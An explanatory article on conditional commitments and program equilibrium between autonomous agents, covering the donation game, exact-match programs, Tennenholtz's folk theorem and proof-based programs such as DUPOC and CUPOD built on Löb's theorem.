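# Machine-readable commitments and conditional cooperation between autonomous agents

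## What a conditional commitment is and why it can change the outcome

A conditional commitment is a binding statement that an agent will act in a certain way if a stated condition about the other agents holds. For example, a shop that advertises a product at $500 and promises to match any competitor's price ties its own price to what other shops do. Software agents acting for a person or a firm can make such commitments more exactly, because a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. One agent publishes its program, the others read it and publish theirs, and the programs together determine what every agent does, without bargaining. Most of the theory of conditional commitments comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it starts from a case in which cooperation fails.

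### The donation game

Two agents, Row and Column, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment with such a game in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

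If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, defecting is better by exactly 1, the amount Row gives up by cooperating. One action strictly dominates another when it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating here. Row can reach this conclusion without any opinion about Column's character or intelligence. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

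A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, since an agent that switches to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because an agent that switches to defecting rises from 2 to 3. This analysis assumes that the payoffs already include everything the agents care about. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls that assumption fundamental to such games being dilemmas. If an agent valued the other's gains for their own sake, the game would have different payoffs.

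### Committing with and without a condition

Suppose Row can bind itself before the choice and Column can see this. If Row commits to cooperate whatever Column does, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects and Row gets −1. An unconditional commitment to cooperate amounts to cooperating early, and it is a bad idea for the same reason that cooperating is.

Row might instead commit to cooperating if Column cooperates and defecting otherwise. Column now gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. It can no longer get 3, because that would require defecting while Row cooperates, which Row's commitment rules out. Column therefore cooperates out of self-interest. Row also gets 2, which is why the commitment was worth making. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same distinction, stating that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma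 but an unconditional one is not. It adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

The condition does not change the outcome by itself, however. If Column moves first and Row second, with no commitment on either side, Row does better to defect once Column has cooperated. Column can foresee this, and so defects too. David Hume described this case in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither trusts the other to return a day's help, so both lose their harvests. A private rule of imitating Column does not help Row either. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by imitating but 3 by defecting, so Row would drop the rule. For the rule to work, Column has to see it before acting, and Row has to be unable to drop it.

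Schelling (1956) considered both requirements in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He studied how a party can gain by giving up its freedom of choice, and he noted that committing to an act is sometimes not enough and the party must commit to a "conditional choice". He distinguished two uses of such commitments. A threat binds someone to an act that they would have no reason to carry out when the time came, such as a costly strike over a few cents of wages. A promise binds them to the other party when an agreement leaves a temptation to cheat. For example, a corporation can borrow because others can sue it, which makes its promise to repay credible. Some commitments must be both a threat and a promise. In the donation game, only the promise needs to be binding. Row would defect against a defector anyway, because 0 is better than −1, but without a binding promise Row would also defect against a cooperator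 to get 3 instead of 2.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Other arrangements also lead self-interested agents to cooperate, and they are easy to confuse with conditional commitments.

A contract with payments changes the payoffs of the game. Suppose Row and Column agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and a lone cooperator gets −1 + 2 = 1, while the payments cancel out if both defect. If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, and neither agent needs to make its choice conditional on the other's. The agreement has to be mutual, though. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each agent commits to unilaterally will not produce cooperation in the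 Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs must also be transferable, which they often are not.

A mediator is a third party that acts for whoever delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the donation game, its plan could be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then never does worse than it would by acting for itself. The condition is part of the mediator's plan, and the agents only decide whether to delegate. A navigation service works this way when it chooses routes for all the drivers who let it.

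Conditional commitments are meant for agents that meet only once. In repeated play, reciprocity can sustain cooperation without any binding commitment. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that Column cooperates until Row first defects and then defects forever. Row can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) from always cooperating and 3 from defecting at once, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. This reasoning fails if both know which round is the last, because they will defect in that round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

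Tewolde and colleagues prove that under all three arrangements, rational players can reach any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the base game (the underlying interaction with nothing added). In the repeated case, this holds only if δ is high enough. They also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each arrangement. These arrangements, like conditional commitments, therefore make cooperation a possible result for rational agents but not the only one.

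### If each waits for the other

In the example above, Row made a conditional statement and Column answered with a plain action. Two autonomous agents have no such division of roles, and both may want to publish "I cooperate if you do." Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. The problem is who sends first. He proposed breaking the sum into many small contributions so that neither party ever risks more than one of them. This in effect turns the single encounter into a repeated one.

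When the encounter cannot be divided, the difficulty is as much about logic as about trust. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, and nothing determines which one occurs. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits both commitments. Similarly, if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

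One solution is a convention for cases where the players' rules don't determine a single outcome. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players submit rules such as "I go on vacation if you go." If several outcomes fit the rules and one is at least as good for everybody as all the others, that one counts as agreed. In every other unclear case, all players receive the worst payoff in the game. Under this convention, two matchers in the donation game cooperate. But something must impose the worst payoff, and with four or more players this penalty can sustain any combination of actions in equilibrium, because a player who deviates only causes a disagreement that gives everyone the worst payoff. Bastianello and Ismail therefore turn to a more demanding notion of equilibrium.

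Nigel Howard had taken another approach in 1971, which he called metagames. He arranged conditional strategies in levels. On the first level, both players choose plain actions. On the second, Column chooses a rule for answering Row's action. On the third, Row chooses a rule for answering Column's rule, and so on. Each level refers only to the one below it, so the rules can't be circular. Mutual cooperation first appears as an equilibrium on the third level, when Column imitates Row, and Row cooperates if Column's rule is imitation and defects against any other rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how two players would settle which level they are on and which of them is the imitator.

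Kalai and colleagues avoid the ladder. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer of known type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Every pairing has exactly one result because the types are known before either lawyer acts. With the payoffs of the donation game, hiring the flexible lawyer always gives a spouse a payoff at least as high as any other choice, and two spouses who both do so get 2 each.

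### Programs that read programs

A program's text can serve as the commitment device. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the metagames) imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's program as data. Howard credits Preston McAfee with reaching the central result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz introduced the name and the general definition in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), wanting to give a precise meaning to the sentence "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

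The two-player definition, in the form that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give it, runs as follows. Take a base game in which player *i* receives the payoff *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂) when the players take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. Fix a set Σ of admissible programs. For every action, Σ must contain the program that ignores its input and always takes that action. Write run(*p*, *q*) for the action that program *p* outputs after reading program *q*. In the program game each player submits one program from Σ, and the programs *p*₁ and *p*₂ give player *i* the payoff

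*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(run(*p*₁, *p*₂), run(*p*₂, *p*₁)).

A pair (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) is a program equilibrium if, for every program *p* in Σ,

*U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*, *p*₂\*) and *U*₂(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₂(*p*₁\*, *p*).

In a program equilibrium, neither player gains by replacing only its own program, so it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs. If Row switches to defecting in the base game, Column's action stays the same and Row gains 1. If Row switches to a program that defects in the program game, Column's program stays the same, but its output may change because its input has changed. Always defecting no longer dominates, because against a suitable program it earns 0 when another choice would have earned 2.

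Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players submit the program that always defects, neither program's action depends on what it reads, so a player that replaces its own program gets 0 at best.

When programs read each other's text instead of waiting for an action, there is no ambiguity about who moves, but each program must still work out an action from what it reads. The natural method is to run the other program and see what it does, but Howard saw that two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. A program can avoid this regress by checking whether the other's text is identical to its own or, more flexibly, by searching for a proof that the other will cooperate.

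### What the model takes for granted

The definition idealises real agents in four ways. The first is that each program receives the exact text of the program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because in practice an outsider may be able to question a deployed AI model without having access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The published program is also the one that runs, and the agent then takes the action it selects. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the chosen actions, so the model assumes that somebody does. Without these assumptions, Column could publish a cooperative program, run one that defects, and collect a payoff of 3.

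Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, so every program halts and returns an action. He gives the owner of a faulty program a payoff worse than any in the base game.

Lastly, nobody can change a program after submitting it. This may be the hardest of the four to achieve. In an example from Schelling, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The seller now seems to have no choice, but can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If that works, the commitment is gone. Commitments that nobody can undo also carry risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists AI agents as one possible way to make complex conditional commitments credible, and warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave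 no recourse when the stakes are high.

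## Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that cooperates on a condition compares two texts. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects:

```
exact_match(other_text):
    if other_text == my_text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Howard named it MIRROR, and Tennenholtz later generalised the idea to all finite games. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, after the clique of identical programs it cooperates with.

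### Two copies in the donation game

Suppose Row and Column both submit the exact-match program. Row's program receives Column's text, compares it with its own character by character, finds no difference and cooperates. Column's program does the same, so both players get 2.

Suppose Column submits the program that always defects. The texts differ, so Row's program defects too, and both players get 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while the other program defects. The exact-match program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too.

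To prove that two copies form a program equilibrium, write *E* for the exact-match program and let Column replace it with any other program *p*. The text of *p* differs from that of *E*, so Row's program defects. Column then gets −1 if *p* cooperates and 0 if it defects. Hence

*U*₂(*E*, *p*) ≤ 0 < 2 = *U*₂(*E*, *E*),

and the same holds for Row by symmetry. The proof covers every possible *p*, however sophisticated. A program that could predict exactly what *E* will do would gain nothing from the prediction, because *E* has already responded to the change of text.

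Howard wanted to clarify an argument for cooperating that Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. The usual objection is that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. In the program game, however, the programs check whether they are identical, so a player who submits a different program changes what the other program does.

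In one example of Howard's tournament, five exact-match programs and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Each exact-match program meets four copies and five defectors, so with the donation game's payoffs it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 8. Each defector scores 0. A few defectors entering a population of exact-match programs would therefore do badly.

### How a program can refer to its own text

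The variable `my_text` in the pseudocode stands for the program's own text, but a program cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain the quotation, and so on without end. Tennenholtz's programming language solves this with a keyword that refers to the program's own file. Howard showed that the keyword is not necessary.

Howard's method is easiest to follow in its English version. The algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The quotation contains only half of the algorithm, but using it for both checks covers the whole text.

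Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines. Eighteen are instructions, the next eighteen store those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the stored lines twice and compares them with the other program's lines, adding the word DATA to each stored line on the second pass. Programmers call this technique quining. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text this way in any general-purpose language.

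Howard points out that a small change to the method gives two different programs, P and Q, which cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. Programs can therefore cooperate without being identical, as long as each one's text matches what the other checks for.

### The folk theorem for program games

The equilibrium proof used only two facts about the donation game. A player who submits the expected text earns 2, and the other program can limit a player who submits anything else to 0. Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends this reasoning to every finite game and to many outcomes besides mutual cooperation.

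The theorem allows programs to output mixed actions, meaning probabilities with which to take each action. A pair of payoffs is feasible in Tennenholtz's sense if some pair of mixed actions, drawn independently, produces it on average. Player 1's security level is

*v*₁ = min over σ₂ of max over *a*₁ of *u*₁(*a*₁, σ₂),

where σ₂ stands for a mixed action of player 2 and *a*₁ for an action of player 1. This is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 1 responds as well as possible. In the donation game it is 0 for both players. Column can hold Row to 0 by defecting, and Row can make sure of 0 by defecting.

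For two players, the theorem states that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least its security level.

The proof starts from a target, a pair of mixed actions that gives each player at least its security level. For each player it also fixes a punishment, the mixed action with which the other player holds it to that level. Each player then submits a program that plays its part of the target if the other program's text is the expected one and plays the punishment otherwise. If both do so, they reach the target. If one player submits something else, the other's program plays the punishment, and the deviating player gets at most its security level. The target gives it at least that much, so it gains nothing by deviating.

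Conversely, every equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays a mixed action that guarantees that level.

Folk theorems for repeated games use the same threat, but the punishment comes in later rounds. A program game has only one round, and the program punishes a deviation within it because it reads the other player's program before acting.

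The target need not treat the players equally. Suppose that Row is to cooperate half the time and Column always. Row's expected payoff is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and Column's is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. One program can serve both players:

```
unequal(other_text, my_role):
    if other_text != my_text:
        defect
    else if my_role == Row:
        cooperate with probability 1/2
    else:
        cooperate
```

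If Column submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 0 instead of 0.5. If Row submits any other program, it also gets at most 0, instead of 2.5. Neither can gain by switching, so this too is a program equilibrium. But half the time Row's program defects while Column's cooperates, and Column gets −1, which is worse than mutual defection. An equilibrium program can therefore be exploitable, even though the exact-match program is not.

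More generally, suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff is then 3*q* − *p*, and Column's is 3*p* − *q*. By the theorem, every combination of *p* and *q* for which neither expected payoff is negative gives an equilibrium outcome. The programs can therefore sustain any arrangement in which neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other.

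With more than two players, Tennenholtz has everybody submit the same text, which contains a table of punishments. The table lists what each of the other players must do if player *i*'s text differs, for every *i*. Each program uses its own player number to find its part, and compares the other texts with its own one by one.

### From programs to commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues apply the same logic to any set of commitment devices, not just code, as long as every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions. Programs meet this condition, and so do the divorce lawyers in their example.

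Newspaper advertisements can also fit this model. Suppose two shops each advertise a price and a rule for responding to the other's advertised price. If both advertise $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's advertised price, both sell at $450. The promises would contradict each other if they depended on the prices the shops end up charging, because each shop would have to charge less than the other, but they depend only on the advertised prices.

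The choice of devices needs some restriction, however. If the only device available always cooperated, any two players would cooperate, but this would not show what self-interested players can achieve by themselves. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the work by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, contrasts its approach with research in which an outside authority designs a replacement game and requires everyone to play it. In their model, commitment must be voluntary. Each player must have a neutral device for every action in the base game, which takes that action whatever the other player chooses. The other player's devices must respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices.

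A spouse who goes to the divorce settlement without a lawyer, for instance, may cooperate or be aggressive, and the other side's lawyer cannot know in advance which. Without this second condition, nobody could really stay uncommitted, because the other devices could read a player's planned action and respond to it. The program game does not meet this condition, because although it includes programs that always take one action, other programs can read which action that is.

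### Which kinds of randomisation each theorem allows

Kalai and colleagues also reach payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem does not. They illustrate the gap with a game in which two players each fight or relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's security level is 2. If the players tossed a coin to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this because they draw their actions independently. If each fights with probability *x*, each expects 10*x* − 8*x*², which is at most 3.125, at *x* = 5/8. At that probability, both fight or both relinquish more than half the time, and in those cases neither player gets the prize of 10.

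Kalai and colleagues show how two players can randomize jointly without a shared coin. Each device in their proof specifies a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, they add their numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remainder to draw the outcome. Suppose that Row fights and Column relinquishes when the remainder is below one half, and the reverse happens otherwise. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder is 0.3, and Row gets the 10. If one player picks its number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely, so the other player's choice of number cannot bias the lottery. If the devices specify different lotteries, both take their fallback actions. Each player chooses a fallback that holds the other to its security level, which in this game means fighting.

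The two theorems therefore place the randomness differently:

| | Tennenholtz | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **What a player submits** | One definite program | A device chosen at random |
| **What it outputs** | Probabilities over actions | A definite action |
| **Payoffs in equilibrium** | At least the security level, from independent draws | At least the security level, from any joint lottery |
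| **Best equal payoff when both can fight** | 3.125 | 5 |

The lottery works only if neither player knows the other's number when choosing its own. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic substitute in which a player publishes the product of either two or three large prime numbers. Nobody else can feasibly tell whether there are two or three until the player reveals them. A random sequence that both programs can read would also work. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) includes one in a version of the program game.

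In the donation game, joint lotteries can't produce any expected payoffs that players couldn't get by randomizing independently. A player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other player's, so expected payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates.

### Too many equilibria

The theorem allows so many outcomes that it does not predict which one will occur. In the donation game, the players can sustain equal cooperation, the split of 2.5 and 0.5, its mirror image, or no cooperation. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that research on program games has concentrated on the equilibria rather than on what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

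Programs that compare texts can easily fail to cooperate. For example, Row might submit the program that gives Row 2.5, while Column submits the mirror-image program that gives Column 2.5. Each program is part of an equilibrium, but their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 0. The same happens if one player submits one of these unequal-payoff programs and the other submits the ordinary exact-match program.

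Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria need a high degree of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They write that this is hard to imagine without communication but fairly likely if the parties can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. This reply is reasonable for the exact-match program, because if Row sends Column a copy of the text it is about to submit, and Column believes the message, Column can do no better than to submit the same text. But the players then exchange messages before they commit, and part of the appeal of published commitments was that agents could do without this.

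The 2007 version of the paper also suggests a default, such as the lottery that gives the highest total payoff, which players could adopt without describing it in full. In the donation game the total is 2(*p* + *q*), so the default would be mutual cooperation. This helps players who only need to pick the same equilibrium, but it does not settle a conflict between players who prefer different ones, since a player who expects 2.5 has no reason to accept a default of 2.

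### One extra space

Exact matching can fail even when both players want the same outcome. Howard noted that anyone can make a new program that recognises only itself by copying the BASIC program, adding spaces to one line, and changing the stored copy of that line to match. The old and new programs defect against each other, although each cooperates with its own copies. In the donation game, a single extra space would reduce each player's payoff from 2 to 0.

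The result is worse if someone adds the space to an instruction but forgets to update the stored copy, because the edited program still checks for the original text. It cooperates with the original program, which defects against it, so the edited program's owner gets −1. Two copies of the edited program defect against each other.

Translating the program into another programming language changes every line, so it has the same effect as the extra space. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques. Cooper and colleagues call the equilibria "extremely fragile" and give the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the program.

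The theorem still holds, since it shows only that no player gains by deviating from an equilibrium that both are already playing. A correctly written exact-match program also fails safely, since its owner never gets −1. But two developers with no prior contact would almost never write identical files, so their programs would do no better than programs that always defect.

Several repairs still compare program texts but don't require an exact match. A program could carry a list of texts with which it will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues regard this as only a patch, because the programmer has to find out beforehand which programs would cooperate in return. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine, or section of code, that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would let the programs differ in everything else, though Howard's immediate aim was to answer the objection that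 two players with identical programs are really one individual. The comparison then has to establish that the other program uses the subroutine, since a defector could include it and never run it. The economist Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which also cooperates with programs similar to it in a precisely defined sense.

No algorithm can check whether any two programs behave the same way regardless of how they are written, though such a check would be better than comparing their text. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding questions about program behavior. But a program doesn't need an answer in every case if it can defect whenever it fails to find one. Some later designs therefore search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, while others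 run the other program and respond to what it does.

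## Cooperating when the other's cooperation can be proved

Two programs can behave the same way without sharing a line of code, so instead of comparing text, a program can search for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The programs in this section search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or in an extension of it. These axioms are enough to reason about software because numbers can encode programs and every step of their execution. The two programs can be written in different programming languages.

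### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch, Dennis and Russell study two programs of this kind in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and CUPOD for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Each program searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters, where *k* is its proof budget.

```
DUPOC(k)(other_text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
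       the other program cooperates with DUPOC(k):
        cooperate
    else:
        defect

CUPOD(k)(other_text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       the other program defects against CUPOD(k):
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

In the simplest version, DUPOC and CUPOD both go through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and check whether it proves the required statement. The list is finite, so the search always ends. If it ends without a proof, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

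A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. DUPOC cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, so if the proof system is sound, the other program does cooperate. DUPOC is therefore unexploitable, and in the donation game its owner never gets −1. By the same reasoning, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so its owner never gets 3. But a defector can exploit CUPOD if CUPOD fails to prove that it will defect.

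Critch and colleagues show how much the budget matters by testing two versions of CUPOD against a program that always defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates, and its owner gets −1, because no proof of the other program's defection fits into ten characters. With a budget of one billion characters, CUPOD defects, because the proof that such a simple program defects is far shorter than that. DUPOC(10), by contrast, defects against every program, including its own copy, because no proof of the other program's cooperation fits into ten characters.

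### What DUPOC does against itself

Suppose Row and Column both submit DUPOC(*k*) with a very large *k*. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Row's program therefore seems to need a proof that Column's program finds a proof that Row's program finds a proof, and so on. No finite proof could contain the whole chain, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect.

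Both programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several presentations. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for the statement that *P* has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem states:

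If Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the premise "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only for statements it can already prove, even though anyone who believes the system is sound will accept the premise for every *P*. If *P* is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the premise amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

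Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. DUPOC's cooperation with its copy has the same structure. If there is a proof that the two programs cooperate, both find it and cooperate.

Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, whereas DUPOC stops at *k* characters. Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited resources. Let *C*[*k*] be the statement that DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with a copy of itself, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". The bounded theorem then states:

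If the system proves, for all *k* above some *k*₁, that □ₖ*C*[*k*] → *C*[*k*], then there is a *k*₂ such that for every *k* above *k*₂, *C*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters.

DUPOC's own code guarantees the premise. The conclusion is plausible because a single proof of fixed length can cover all large values of *k* at once. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing that number down, which takes few characters (a billion has ten digits). The total length therefore grows much more slowly than the budget, so the proof fits within the budget once *k* is large enough.

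### The argument in four steps

Critch and colleagues summarise the proof behind the theorem in four steps. Write *C* for "both programs cooperate", and leave the budgets aside.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *C*). Arithmetic allows such sentences for much the same reason that a program can contain a description of its own text.

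2. Show that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of *C*. Suppose somebody has a proof of Ψ. The system can check it and so prove □Ψ. But Ψ itself says that □Ψ implies *C*, so *C* follows. Hence □Ψ → □*C*. This step uses nothing about the programs' strategies.

3. Use the programs' code. If *C* has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so □*C* → *C*. Together with the second step, this gives □Ψ → *C*, which is exactly what Ψ says. Ψ is therefore true.

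4. The first three steps are themselves a proof of Ψ, so □Ψ holds, and by the third step *C* follows.

Because the sentence Ψ refers to itself, a proof of cooperation doesn't have to spell out every level of one program reasoning about the other. The regress argument depended on the assumption that it does.

The same argument does not prove mutual defection, although that outcome seems equally consistent. DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, so a prediction of cooperation can make itself true. A proof of defection would have no effect on what DUPOC does.

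Two DUPOCs with large budgets also form a program equilibrium, in which each owner gets 2. A player who submits a different program could get more only by defecting while the other player's DUPOC cooperates, which can't happen because DUPOC is unexploitable.

An extra space in one program breaks exact matching but not this equilibrium, because the proof depends on what the other program does rather than its exact text. Critch and colleagues describe a broad class of programs with which DUPOC cooperates, roughly those that cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy to verify. The result also extends to programs that randomize. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. If *q* is at least one half and the budgets are large, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random draws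 are independent. With *q* = 0.9, these probabilities are 80% and 81%.

### Why two CUPODs defect

Two CUPODs defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier program because it cooperates by default and never exploits anyone. Each CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, so a proof that both defect would make both defect, just as a proof that both cooperate would make two DUPOCs cooperate. The bounded theorem therefore applies without change, and for large *k* both programs find such a proof.

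With a budget of ten characters, the two would cooperate, because neither could prove anything about the other. A larger budget thus lowers each owner's payoff from 2 to 0, while for two DUPOCs it raises the payoff from 0 to 2. Critch and colleagues, who model institutions such as companies as programs, argue that two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then open their rules to each other, the prediction of mutual defection can be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies first.

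### Proving "if I cooperate, you cooperate"

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove outright that the other program cooperates. This seems stricter than "I will cooperate if you will," the sentence with which conditional commitments began. Critch and colleagues therefore also define CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It searches for a proof of that implication, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

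CIMCIC is also unexploitable. It cooperates only when it has a proof that if it cooperates, the other program does too. Because the proof system is sound, the other program does cooperate whenever CIMCIC does.

Two CIMCICs with identical texts cooperate, because the statement each must prove has the form "if *P*, then *P*", which is trivially true. When a CIMCIC meets a DUPOC, a short proof that both cooperate can be extended in a few lines to the proof each is searching for. The prediction of mutual cooperation is again self-fulfilling, and both cooperate when their budgets are large.

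In formal logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false. CIMCIC defects against a program that always defects, so the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, the other program cooperates" is true in this case. But CIMCIC finds no proof of it. If it did, it would cooperate and the statement would be false, which is impossible because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

The same feature of logic undermines a related program, DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against a program that always cooperates, contrary to what Critch and colleagues stated. If DIMCID proves the conditional, it defects, which makes the "if" part false and the conditional true whatever the other program does. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds such a proof once its budget is large enough,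 so it defects against every program, even if its designer meant it to cooperate cautiously.

A related design gives groups a simpler argument than Löb's. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains in ordinary words. Let *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it can verify that it will. Suppose that the members cooperate once they verify that the group is trustworthy, and that this fact is itself provable: □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The lemma concludes that *x* is provable, as follows:

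- If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, because *x* implies □*x* → *x*.
- A proof that everyone cooperates would therefore yield a proof that the group is trustworthy.
- By assumption, everyone would then cooperate. So □*x* → *x*, which means that the group is trustworthy.
- This reasoning is a proof, so the group is verifiably trustworthy, and by assumption everyone cooperates.

The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem, and it needs no self-referential sentence like Ψ. But the lemma does not limit the length of proofs, and the discussion below the post contains only a sketch of a bounded version, without the proof lengths worked out.

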